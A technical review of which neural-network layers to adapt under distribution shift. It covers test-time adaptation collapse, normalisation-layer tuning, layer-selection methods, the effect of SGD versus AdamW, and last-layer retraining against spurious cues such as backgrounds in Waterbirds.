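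When the parameters reset after every image, changing all the layers works best on both data sets. One or two steps on a single image can do little lasting damage, but they also give the first layer little chance to improve. When the changes accumulate across images, changing only the first layer works better than changing all of them. It gains 7.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, while changing all the layers does worse than it did with resets.

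The accuracy gained by adapting the first layer online on CIFAR-10-C comes largely from images with noise. Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 68.1% under Gaussian noise and from 55.2% to 71.1% under shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in low light. Under a change of brightness it rose only from 85.9% to 86.7%, while adapting all layers with resets (episodic MEMO) reached 88.2%. Episodic MEMO on all layers also did better under elastic distortion, which bends the shapes in the picture, with 79.0% against 76.9% for the first layer online.

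### The collapse to 1.8%

An accuracy of 1.8% is 36 correct answers in 2,000, not far from the 0.1% expected from random guessing among a thousand classes. The untuned network gets that many right in about its first 80 images, so the adapting network must have failed very early in the stream.

The entropy loss uses no labels, so it falls as the network becomes more confident, whether or not its answers are correct. A network that assigns every image to the same class with certainty reaches the minimum entropy of zero. Resetting the parameters keeps MEMO from moving far towards that solution. In online adaptation, a step towards a confident wrong answer stays in the parameters and makes the next wrong answer more likely. Lee and colleagues describe the damage as distortion of the pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues had studied with labelled data.

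Changing only the early layers makes the useless solution harder to reach, because the frozen later layers keep computing the same functions, but accuracy can still fall. Online tuning of the first layer alone lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 46.5% on foggy ImageNet images and from 53.3% to 48.9% on images with altered contrast.

The 1.8% figure also probably overstates the danger of changing all layers. On ImageNet-C, Lee and colleagues did no tuning and used the learning rate published for the original, episodic form of MEMO. On CIFAR-10-C, where they did tune the settings, changing all layers online beat no adaptation by 1.9 points.

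Collapse can also occur when no layer of the image network changes. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 adaptation methods on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its representation with a vector computed from a text description of each class. One method, TPT, tunes only a few learnable tokens in the text and normally resets them after every image. Without the resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating in the unlabelled signal, which resets prevent whichever parameters the method updates.

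### Normalisation layers

Most work on test-time adaptation restricts the changes in another way. It changes a few parameters at every depth instead of all the parameters at one depth. These parameters belong to the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. For each channel, meaning one entry of the representation, such a layer computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β,

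where μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift.

Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, normalises each channel at test time with averages of the mean μ and standard deviation σ stored from the source data, and a corruption can make these wrong. Suppose a channel has μ = 2 and σ = 1 on clean images, with scale γ = 1 and shift β = 0. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1. If fog lowers the channel's mean to 1 and its standard deviation to 0.5, the corresponding value is 1.5, which the stored statistics turn into −0.5. Replacing μ and σ with values measured on a batch of foggy images brings the result back to 1, without labels or gradients.

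Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes μ and σ from each image's representation, so there are no stored statistics to correct and only γ and β are left to tune. Tent, a widely used method from 2020, tunes them by lowering the entropy of the network's predictions. In the vision transformer ViT-Base, they make up about 38,000 of some 86 million parameters. *HyperTTA* (2025), a typical recent example, works on images that record many wavelengths of light. It tunes only γ and β in a transformer's layer normalisation and resets them after each image or batch.

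Normalisation layers can undo any corruption that stretches and shifts each channel separately. They cannot mix channels or reshape a filter, so they could not build the wider edge filter described earlier. Tuning so few parameters can still give a poor fit. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (Tan, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in labelled experiments, tuning γ and β works only as well as the target sample represents the target domain. In the paper's simulations, multiplying the tuned γ by a single number raised accuracy in 1,326 of 1,815 cases, by 2.4 points on average. The researchers chose that number for its effect on accuracy, so the gain is an upper limit for this kind of correction.

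The CLIP comparison by Huang and colleagues shows which shifts can be repaired well by changing normalisation layers. The natural shifts they test include sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | What it updates | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPS | A shift to each class's text vector | 63.0 | 27.4 |
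| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6 | 26.9 |
| SAR | Normalisation layers, using selected images | 57.5 | 31.6 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with evidence from image patches | 57.9 | 35.0 |

CLIP's text vectors act as its classification head, because each class's score depends on how well the image's representation matches that class's vector. TPS is therefore close to last-layer tuning, and it is best on natural shifts and weak on corruptions. The best normalisation method shows the opposite pattern. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found using labels, but the choice of images and training signal mattered at least as much as the choice of layer. Tent changes the same kind of layer as DeYO, yet it trails DeYO by 8 points on corruptions and even falls slightly behind TPS there.

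Lee and colleagues also tried freezing some layers within Tent. They report that this did not produce the results they expected, and they dropped it. Their evidence on unlabelled adaptation therefore comes only from MEMO.

### Which layers to adapt at test time

Studies since 2025 have examined whether to change every normalisation layer or to change other layers instead. For corrupted images, most favour changing layers in the first half of the network, though seldom the very first layer.

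In *ZOTTA*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026) adapted the layer normalisation of a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C, three consecutive layers at a time. Changing layers 3 to 5 (numbered from 0) worked better than changing all of them, and layers 6 to 8 did worse. Including layer 0 caused a noticeable drop, which they attribute to changing low-level features that should stay fixed. This conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that the first layer is the one to change, although Lee and colleagues changed filter weights and *ZOTTA* changed normalisation scales and shifts.

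Part of the advantage over changing all layers comes from their training method, which estimates gradients from random perturbations. The estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows, so changing fewer layers helps regardless of which ones. That cannot explain the difference between layers 3 to 5 and layers 6 to 8, which have the same number of parameters. They also tested EATA, which uses ordinary gradients. It reached 66.5% when adapting all normalisation layers and 59.4% when adapting only those in the last two blocks, compared with 55.5% without adaptation.

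To find the layers automatically, Zhang and colleagues take 64 clean and 64 corrupted images and sort their representations at each layer into two clusters. If the clusters separate clean from corrupted images, the corruption is still visible at that layer. In ViT-Base, the separation was clear in the shallow layers and fell to chance in the deep ones. *LeanTTA* (2025), which adapts compressed networks on small devices, reports nearly the opposite pattern, with mostly larger gaps between training and test statistics in the deeper layers. Yet leaving out the shallow layers reduced the gains from adaptation. A change near the input passes through every later layer, so large gaps in the deep layers don't necessarily mean that those are the layers to repair.

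*FORGE* (2026) tests whether a choice of layers carries over to new corruptions. It ranks a network's 21 adaptable layers on some CIFAR-10 corruptions and measures the gain from adapting them on others. Adapting all 21 layers raised accuracy by 18.4 points and adapting the best eight raised it by 19.6, while about three layers were enough for 93% of the full gain. Five of the six most important layers were the same in both sets of corruptions, so a developer could choose them before deployment. The 1.2-point advantage over adapting all the layers is about as small as those Lee and colleagues found with labels.

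Other groups update layers other than normalisation layers. *Exploring Test Time Adaptation for Subcortical Segmentation of the Fetal Brain* (2025) notes that changing only normalisation layers may limit the kinds of shift a method can handle. *FoCTTA* (2025) avoids relying on batch statistics because they are reliable only with large batches. It instead updates five layers of other types, chosen by the size of their gradients, and these turned out to be shallow. Choosing the layers by either of two other measures reduced accuracy below that of the unadapted network. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) also updates only shallow layers, which on CIFAR-10-C are the first block of its network.

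The criteria for choosing layers conflict. PALM, one of the methods in the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), selects the layers with the smallest gradients, on the grounds that these are the most uncertain about the new conditions. What a gradient indicates depends on the loss used to compute it, and several losses can be used without labels.

In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) adapted a ResNet-18 one block at a time on DomainBed, a collection of data sets whose images differ in source or style, such as photographs and sketches. The best block differed between shifts within the same data set and, for a single shift, between unsupervised losses. On shifts they picked because the choice of block mattered most there, the best block gave 64.1%, the worst gave 43.5%, and adapting all blocks gave 53.6%,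 about the same as a random block. *FORGE* found a stable ranking, but it compared only corruptions, which all act on the pixels.

Finding the best block in that experiment requires labels. Sahoo and colleagues propose a substitute, GALA, which compares each layer's next update with the sum of its recent updates. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layer is probably making progress, and if not, it is probably following noise. For each image, GALA changes only the layer whose updates agree best, or none if no layer passes a threshold. It reached 59.4% on the same shifts.

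They also ran it on a sequence of 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions without a break, using the network's own predictions as training labels. Without adaptation the network made errors on 43.5% of the images. Adapting all layers raised that to 88.7%, close to the 90% of a network that always gives the same answer, and GALA lowered it to 28.7%. (The paper's caption calls these figures accuracies, but its text treats them as errors.)

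## New subtypes, hospitals and regions: where the best layers vary

Lee and colleagues tested two feature-level shifts, Living-17 and Entity-30. Both data sets regroup ImageNet photographs into broad classes. The photographs are clear, but the source and target data contain different subtypes of each class.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

Lee and colleagues tuned a ResNet-50 on 50 labelled target images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent on other target images, with standard errors in brackets.

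| What training may change | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.7 (1.8) | 58.6 (1.1) |
| All layers | 92.8 (0.7) | 79.3 (0.6) |
| The best single block | 93.2 (0.3) | 81.2 (0.6) |
| All layers, with a penalty on parameter changes | 93.4 (0.5) | 78.4 (0.1) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, first to last | 90.1 (0.1) | 69.9 (3.0) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, last to first | 90.6 (0.2) | 77.8 (0.5) |

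On Entity-30, the best block beat full fine-tuning by 1.9 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests a real advantage, but three runs per method are too few to be conclusive. On Living-17, the gap of 0.4 points is within the standard errors, and full fine-tuning with a penalty scored as well as the best block, so the choice of layers made no measurable difference.

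The unfreezing schedules on Entity-30 give a clearer sign of where the shift lies. Unfreezing the last layers first beat starting with the first layers by 7.9 points, whereas starting with the first layers did better on corrupted images. Both schedules did worse than full fine-tuning, so neither is a good repair.

A small example shows why a middle layer might be the one to change. Suppose the early layers of the supermarket scale's network detect whether a surface is leafy, tapered or ridged. A middle layer adds the leafy and tapered signals, and the head predicts "vegetable" if the sum is above 0.5. A cabbage scores 1 for leafy and a carrot scores 1 for tapered, so both are classified as vegetables. Assume for simplicity that an okra pod scores 1 for ridged and 0 for the others. Its sum is then 0, the same as an apple's, so no new head can separate the two. Adding the ridged signal to the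 middle layer's sum repairs okra without changing the results for cabbages and carrots. Making the early "tapered" detector respond to ridges would also repair okra, but it would send false signals to every other class that depends on that detector.

Lee and colleagues have no theorem for this case, because the networks in their proofs have only a first layer and a head. They also describe the location of the best layers loosely, as a middle block in the text and as "later blocks" in the caption of their first figure.

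Living-17 is a weak test of this ResNet-50 for another reason. The network had trained on ImageNet before the source data, and Living-17 is a subset of ImageNet, as Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) note in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*. The network had therefore already learned to classify the "new" animals under their own labels, and they were new only to the 17-class task.

### The same animals with a CLIP transformer

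Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with CLIP ViT-B/16, whose pretraining did not use ImageNet labels. They divided the network into two first layers, four blocks, and the last layers. (ViT-B/16 has twelve attention layers, so each "block" here is probably a group of them.)

| Layers tuned | Accuracy on Living-17 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
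| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layers | 72.6 |
| All | 77.3 |

This result is the best evidence for the rule on feature-level shifts. Accuracy rises steadily up to the third block and then falls. Tuning only the third block beats full fine-tuning by 8.8 points, compared with 0.4 points for the ResNet-50. All standard errors are below 2 points.

However, Lee and colleagues started from a poor network. Kumar, Shen and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the Living-17 source data and tested it on the new subtypes without using target labels. It reached 80.0% with one common training method and 82.8% with another, more than Lee and colleagues' network achieved after full fine-tuning on 850 target images. In the 2024 version of the paper, a head trained only on source data, on top of CLIP's frozen representation, reached 86.2%, matching the best block in the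 table.

The gap of 15 to 20 points between the two groups' unadapted networks is too large to dismiss, even though their training schedules and test images may differ. CLIP's original representation evidently worked well on the new animals, and source training in Lee and colleagues' experiment probably damaged it. Tuning the third block may have repaired that damage as well as adapting the network to the new subtypes. If so, the best block to tune depends on the source training as well as the shift.

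Probing experiments from 2026 also found the problem in the later layers. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fitted linear probes to each layer of vision transformers and found that the final layers were best on data close to the pretraining data but did worse as the data moved further from it. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same pattern for a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. After full fine-tuning, probe accuracy again rose steadily towards the last layers, so the fine-tuning had repaired them.

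These results fit the idea that later blocks need changing when the classes have new members, but they don't separate that case from corruption. The largest shifts in the second paper were altered contrast and speckle noise, which are input-level shifts by Lee and colleagues' definition. Low probe accuracy at the end of the network also doesn't show where the damage began. Both papers estimate the size of a shift only roughly. *Layer by layer, module by module* uses the gap in performance between the frozen and the fine-tuned network, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* uses accuracy after fine-tuning.

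### A new hospital and a new continent

Nobody designed the next two shifts to occur at a particular level. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect tumour tissue in small patches of microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the target slides come from a hospital that contributed no training data. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images of 62 types of building or land use. Its source images show places around the world from 2002 to 2012, and its target images show Africa in 2017.

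Lee and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on the source data with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient. They then used SGD to tune parts of the model on 100 labelled patches from the new hospital or 62 labelled images of Africa (one per class). The embedding layer in the table is the first layer, which turns each patch of pixels into a vector. Standard deviations across three runs are in brackets.

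| Layers tuned with SGD | FMoW (%) | Camelyon17 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 86.2 |
| Embedding layer | 36.0 (0.1) | 95.6 (0.4) |
| First three attention blocks | 39.8 (1.0) | 92.5 (0.5) |
| Last three attention blocks | 44.9 (2.6) | 87.5 (4.1) |
| Last layer | 36.9 (5.5) | 90.1 (1.5) |
| All | 38.9 (0.5) | 92.3 (1.7) |

The best layers to tune were at opposite ends of the network in the two data sets. On Camelyon17, tuning the embedding layer beat full fine-tuning by 3.3 points, and on FMoW, tuning the last three blocks beat it by 6.0. Both margins are larger than the spread between runs, although the spread is wide for some choices. On FMoW, results from tuning only the last layer varied by 5.5 points, which is unsurprising with one example per class. A sample of 62 images can easily miss much of what has changed in Africa. For this problem, Tan and colleagues define a ratio that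 divides the labelled tuning set's shift from the source data by the whole target domain's shift from the source data.

The Camelyon17 figure is also weaker evidence about new patients than it appears. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the full data set's 455,954 patches come from only 50 slides. *PRISM* (2026) reports that each hospital contributed about ten slides, with the tumour patches concentrated in two or three of them. Lee and colleagues tuned on 100 patches from the target hospital and tested on the rest of its images, so tuning and test patches must often come from the same slide. The 95.6% therefore measures adaptation to those slides, and accuracy on new patients at that hospital could be lower.

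### Sorting the shifts after the fact

Lee and colleagues list Camelyon17 and FMoW separately, as natural shifts, and assign them to levels only when they discuss the results. They describe Camelyon17 as closer to an input-level shift because lighting differs between hospitals, and FMoW as close to a feature-level shift because the shape and spacing of buildings stand out most in satellite images.

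Both descriptions are plausible, but so are others. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) cites earlier work that found staining, the dyeing of tissue for microscopy, to be the main difference between the Camelyon17 hospitals. That supports the input-level label. But the hospitals' patients differ too, which would have justified calling the shift feature-level if changing a late block had worked best. In FMoW, the African images were taken at least five years after the source images, so the cameras, light and ground colour may differ as well as the buildings. An input-level explanation would have been just as easy to write if changing the embedding layer had worked best.

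The two natural shifts therefore illustrate the rule but don't test it. A test would determine the level of each shift before any tuning, from evidence other than which block performed best. Living-17 and Entity-30 come closer to this because their construction determines the level in advance. With CLIP, the rule held clearly on both data sets. With a ResNet-50, it held weakly on Entity-30 and not measurably on Living-17.

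The FMoW result also doesn't quite match the rule it illustrates, that feature-level shifts call for tuning the middle layers. Lee and colleagues never tuned the blocks in the middle of this network by themselves, so we can't tell whether those would have done better.

### A different optimiser and a larger network

SGD has a common alternative called AdamW. For a parameter θ with gradient g and learning rate η, the two rules, leaving out some refinements, are:

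SGD: θ ← θ − η · g

AdamW: θ ← θ − η · m / √v

m is a running average of the gradient g, and v is a running average of g². If one layer's gradients are steadily 5 and another's are steadily 1, SGD moves the first layer five times as far. Under AdamW, m / √v is 1 for both, so they move equally far.

Lee and colleagues repeated the two experiments using AdamW for both source training and tuning. They also tried a larger network, CLIP ViT-L/14, on FMoW.

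| Layers tuned with AdamW | Camelyon17, ViT-B/16 (%) | FMoW, ViT-B/16 (%) | FMoW, ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| All | 96.4 (0.4) | 29.2 (2.6) | 52.9 (1.2) |
| Embedding layer | 96.9 (0.1) | 41.8 (0.1) | 50.1 (1.6) |
| First three attention blocks | 95.0 (0.2) | 26.7 (1.3) | 51.6 (0.9) |
| Last three attention blocks | 96.6 (0.1) | 46.1 (2.3) | 52.4 (0.6) |
| Last layer | 96.7 (0.1) | 42.6 (0.1) | 52.3 (0.3) |

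On Camelyon17, switching the optimiser from SGD raised the unadapted network's accuracy from 86.2% to 96.2% without any labels from the new hospital. That is higher than the best accuracy reached by tuning the SGD-trained network, and it left little to repair. The embedding layer is still the best choice, but its lead over full fine-tuning shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.5, and its lead over the last layer is 0.2 points.

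The gap between hospitals therefore depends partly on the network. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from scratch on three of the hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on new patches from those hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% on the two others. On the same images, an engineer starting from that network would face a far larger gap than one starting from CLIP with AdamW.

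However, AdamW does not always help. Kumar, Shen and colleagues compared networks on Camelyon17, including a ViT-B/16 pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K. After source training, this network reached 92.6% on the new hospital with SGD but 87.9% with AdamW.

On FMoW with ViT-B/16, tuning the last three blocks gives the highest accuracy under both optimisers. Lee and colleagues say that AdamW gives a similar tendency with smaller gaps, but here the gap to full fine-tuning grew from 6.0 points to 16.9, because full fine-tuning dropped to 29.2%, well below the unadapted network's accuracy of about 41.7%. They describe this as instability, and it is hard to explain by overfitting alone. One of the learning rates they tried was 10⁻⁸, which would have left the network almost unchanged after the twenty or so steps in ten passes over 62 images. They chose the learning rate and stopping point by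 accuracy on held-out target images, so that selection must have gone wrong. An engineer with a reliable held-out set would have kept the original network, and the gap would have been about 4 points.

With ViT-L/14, full fine-tuning scored higher than every subset of layers that Lee and colleagues tried. It beat the last three blocks by only half a point, less than the spread between runs, so the two are best treated as tied. Even a tie counts somewhat against the explanation that freezing helps by reducing the overfitting of many parameters to a few examples. By that explanation, freezing should have helped ViT-L/14 more than ViT-B/16, because it has more than three times as many parameters and learned from the same 62 images. However, the larger network also received higher-resolution images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter count.

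### Oversized gradients in the first layer

Kumar, Shen and colleagues studied why the optimiser matters so much. They fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on the source data of each of five data sets, then tested them on the target data without further tuning. Across the 35 combinations, SGD averaged 72.0% and AdamW 76.0%.

To find the reason, they measured the size of each layer's gradient just before training began. In vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the embedding layer's gradients were far larger than those of the other pretrained layers, about five times as large in CLIP ViT-B/16. SGD uses one learning rate for the whole network, so a rate high enough to train the later layers changes the embedding layer too much.

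They froze the embedding layer, which holds about 0.7% of the parameters of a ViT-B/16, and trained everything else with SGD, which raised the average to 76.7%. Freezing it under AdamW gave 76.5%, hardly better than AdamW alone, as expected if AdamW already limits changes to that layer. In CLIP ViT-B/16, reducing the embedding layer's learning rate to a fifth gave most of the benefit of freezing it, with an average of 75.0%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary SGD and 75.9% for freezing.

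The large gradients in the first layers seem to come from pretraining. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) pretrained the same ResNet-50 design once with SGD and once with AdamW, and only the AdamW version had larger gradients in its first layers than in later ones. A transformer-style first layer made little difference. Methods that choose layers by gradient size may therefore select the first layer because of how the network was pretrained, even when the shift is not near the input.

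### Freezing the first layer, or tuning only that layer

On Camelyon17, Kumar, Shen and colleagues did well by freezing the embedding layer, while Lee and colleagues did best by tuning only that layer. These results are compatible because they concern different stages. Kumar, Shen and colleagues froze the layer while training on the source hospitals. Lee and colleagues started with a network trained on source data with no layers frozen, then tuned its embedding layer on patches from the new hospital.

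Lee and colleagues trained their source network in the way Kumar, Shen and colleagues warn against, using SGD without freezing the embedding layer. Their network started at 86.2% on the new hospital, close to the 86.8% of the comparable SGD network of Kumar, Shen and colleagues. Kumar, Shen and colleagues reached 94.3% with no target labels by freezing the embedding layer during source training. Lee and colleagues reached 95.6% by tuning that layer afterwards, with 100 labels for tuning and another 100 for choosing the settings. Much of the gain from tuning the embedding layer may therefore come from undoing what SGD had done to it. In the AdamW results, tuning the layer added only 0.7 points, which is consistent with this explanation.

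But oversized gradients explain only part of the Camelyon17 results. The table gives accuracy on the target data after source training with SGD, either with all layers free or with the first layers frozen.

| Network | Living-17 (%) | Camelyon17 (%) | FMoW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.0 → 83.2 | 86.8 → 94.3 | 37.3 → 40.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 84.2 → 90.5 | 83.2 → 96.5 | 41.0 → 49.9 |
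| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K labels | 89.5 → 88.0 | 92.6 → 93.7 | 33.5 → 34.4 |
| ViT-B/16, no labels (DINO) | 88.2 → 86.7 | 86.9 → 90.6 | 33.6 → 35.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 94.0 → 92.6 | 83.0 → 88.1 | 39.7 → 38.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.3 → 84.1 | 90.4 → 95.2 | 34.1 → 35.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8 → 83.1 | 89.3 → 95.5 | 38.0 → 36.0 |

Freezing the first layers helped all seven networks on Camelyon17. On Living-17 it helped three and hurt four, and on FMoW it helped five and hurt two. The ResNets did not have the unusually large first-layer gradients of the newer networks, yet freezing improved their results on Camelyon17 by 4.8 and 6.2 points. In the controlled comparison on Camelyon17, freezing improved the ResNet-50 pretrained with SGD, which had small first-layer gradients, by 7.3 points and the one pretrained with AdamW by 3.0 points.

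A likely explanation is that first layers trained on a few hospitals' slides adjust to those hospitals' staining. This evidence supports calling Camelyon17 an input-level shift better than Lee and colleagues' own classification does, because it comes from separate experiments that used no target labels. If the explanation is right, the "input-level" label partly reflects how the network was trained. The first layer needs repair partly because source training made it depend on the old hospitals, and a network whose first layer had stayed frozen might need a different repair or none. Neither group reports tuning such a network on the new hospital's slides, which would show how much of the embedding layer's advantage remains.

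## Flipped labels and spurious cues: changing the last layer

Lee and colleagues tested three output-level shifts, CIFAR-Flip, Waterbirds and CelebA, and the last layer was the best unit to tune on all three. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they tuned on 400 labelled images, 100 from each combination of label and cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

| What training may change | CIFAR-Flip | Waterbirds | CelebA |
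|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31.7 (0.3) | 27.8 (1.9) |
| All layers | 85.9 (0.4) | 88.0 (1.2) | 82.2 (1.3) |
| The last layer | 93.8 (0.1) | 89.9 (1.2) | 86.2 (0.8) |
| All layers, with a penalty on parameter changes | 84.2 (1.2) | 87.6 (1.9) | 82.6 (1.8) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, first to last | 81.9 (0.6) | 87.5 (0.2) | 71.9 (0.7) |
| Layers unfrozen step by step, last to first | 84.3 (0.9) | 87.8 (0.1) | 78.5 (2.9) |

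### Relabelling is a change of head

CIFAR-Flip changes every label y to 9 − y, so cats go from class 3 to class 6 and frogs from 6 to 3. Because 9 is odd, no class keeps its label, and every prediction that was correct becomes wrong. The unadapted network can be right only when it mistakes an image for the class it swapped labels with, such as taking a cat for a frog. Its reported accuracy is 0%, presumably because such mistakes were too rare to raise it.

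Reordering the old head's weights and offsets repairs the label flip exactly, with no training. If w_c and b_c are the old head's weights and offset for class c, the new head uses w_{9−c} and b_{9−c} for that class. The new score for class c is then the old score for class 9 − c, so the network's new prediction is 9 minus its old one. The new network is therefore as accurate on the flipped labels as the old network was on the original ones. The penultimate representation z can stay the same, because a photograph of a cat has the same z whichever number stands for "cat".

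This works because the new label depends only on the old one. If the new labels split a class, for example into tabby cats and other cats, z would have to separate two kinds of image that had the same source label, and a new head might fail.

On CIFAR-Flip, tuning only the last layer beat full fine-tuning by 7.9 points, the widest margin on any of the seven data sets where Lee and colleagues compared these methods. The gradient suggests why. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient with respect to z for one image is Σ_c (p_c − t_c) w_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and t_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For a cat that the network recognises with near certainty, p₃ is close to 1 and the new label is 6, so the gradient is about w₃ − w₆. If every layer is free, a training step therefore moves the cat's representation away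 from w₃ and towards w₆, where the frogs are, and moves the frogs towards the cats. This pushes together two groups of images that the network had already separated. Freezing the lower layers prevents this because training can then change only the head's weights.

The learning rates may explain another part of the margin. On CIFAR-Flip, Lee and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for last-layer tuning, but none above 0.001 for any other method. Large steps probably help a head that has to reverse its answers within 15 passes over the data. The schedule that unfreezes the last layers first also starts by training the head, yet it reached only 84.3%, possibly because the head had not finished changing when the lower layers were unfrozen.

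### What the Waterbirds and CelebA figures measure

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are probably worst-group accuracies, although Lee and colleagues call them averages. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues support this reading. Their ResNet-50, trained in the ordinary way, reached 74.9% on the worst Waterbirds group and 46.9% on the worst CelebA group. An average over four equal groups cannot be lower than the worst of them, so that network would average at least 74.9% on a balanced Waterbirds set, more than twice the 31.7% in the table.

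The accuracies before adaptation are low, even for worst-group accuracies. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it still reached 38.4%. The Waterbirds network that Lee and colleagues repaired evidently depended on the background more than most, so an engineer should expect a gain smaller than 58 points from a typical network.

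Most of that gain doesn't depend on the choice of layers, since full fine-tuning achieves 97% of it on Waterbirds and 93% on CelebA. Retraining only the last layer beats full fine-tuning by 1.9 points on Waterbirds, about one standard error of the difference, so chance could explain it. On CelebA the lead is 4.0 points, more than twice the standard error. The order of unfreezing also matters more on CelebA, where starting with the last layers beats starting with the first by 6.6 points, compared with 0.3 on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds results therefore show that a new head is sufficient, but only the CelebA results give much evidence that it is better than retraining everything.

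### How a head comes to depend on the background

Suppose z has only two entries. The first, a, is +1 if the lower layers identify the bird as a waterbird and −1 if they identify it as a landbird. The second, s, is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land one. The head computes 0.3a + 0.7s and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive.

| Image | a (core feature) | s (cue) | Old head, 0.3a + 0.7s | New head, a |
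|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −0.4 (wrong) | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 0.4 (wrong) | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1 |

The old head always predicts the label that usually goes with the background. If the background matches the label in 95% of the training images, it gets 95% of them right and fails on every image in the two rare groups.

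We refit the head by least squares on a set in which all four kinds of image are equally common, with the label y coded as +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The cue s now agrees with the label exactly half the time, so the averages of s·y and a·s are both 0. The average of a·y is 1. The least-squares weights are therefore (1, 0), and the head classifies all four groups correctly. Logistic regression, which fits the probability of each label instead of the value of y, gives weights in the same direction.

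If a were always right, though, ordinary training would have had no reason to use the background. A head of (1, 0) would already fit every training image. Suppose instead that a is wrong for one image in ten, perhaps because the bird is small or half hidden, and that these errors have nothing to do with the background. With equally many waterbirds and landbirds, the averages over the source data are 0.8 for a·y, 0.9 for s·y and 0.72 for a·s. The least-squares weights w₁ and w₂ solve

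w₁ + 0.72 w₂ = 0.8

0.72 w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

which gives about (0.32, 0.67). The head that fails on the rare groups is therefore close to the best linear head for the source data. On balanced data the same calculation gives (0.8, 0), which makes the same predictions as (1, 0).

The example also shows in what sense this is an output-level shift. Consider a representation with a = −1 and s = +1, which means that the bird looks like a landbird and the background is water. In the source data, 68% of the images with this representation are waterbirds whose type the lower layers misread. In the balanced data, only 10% are. The more likely label for the same representation therefore changes from waterbird to landbird, and only the head maps representations to labels.

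The new head gets 90% of the images right in every group, so its average accuracy on data like the source data falls from 95% to 90%. Real networks differ from the example in many ways, including how much of the harm lies in the head, but repairing them this way also lowers their average accuracy on such data.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method that they call deep feature reweighting. It is last-layer retraining on balanced data, and for two classes it runs as follows:

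1. Train the whole network on the source data in the ordinary way, without information about groups.
2. Take labelled images that the network did not train on. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the network and record z for each one.
4. Discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression. With labels y = ±1, this means choosing w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·z + b))) plus λ Σ_j |w_j|.
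5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the ten heads.

The penalty λ Σ_j |w_j| sets many weights to exactly zero. Because z has 2,048 entries and the balanced set is small, a head without the penalty could fit the balanced images perfectly by using entries unrelated to birds. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads on half of the held-out data, chose the λ that worked best on the other half, and then refitted on all of it.

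Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets with BERT, a language transformer. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never", which is more common in contradictions. In CivilComments the task is to spot toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a gender, religion or other identity. The table compares ordinary training, the new head and group DRO, with figures in per cent. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst.

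| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new head | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

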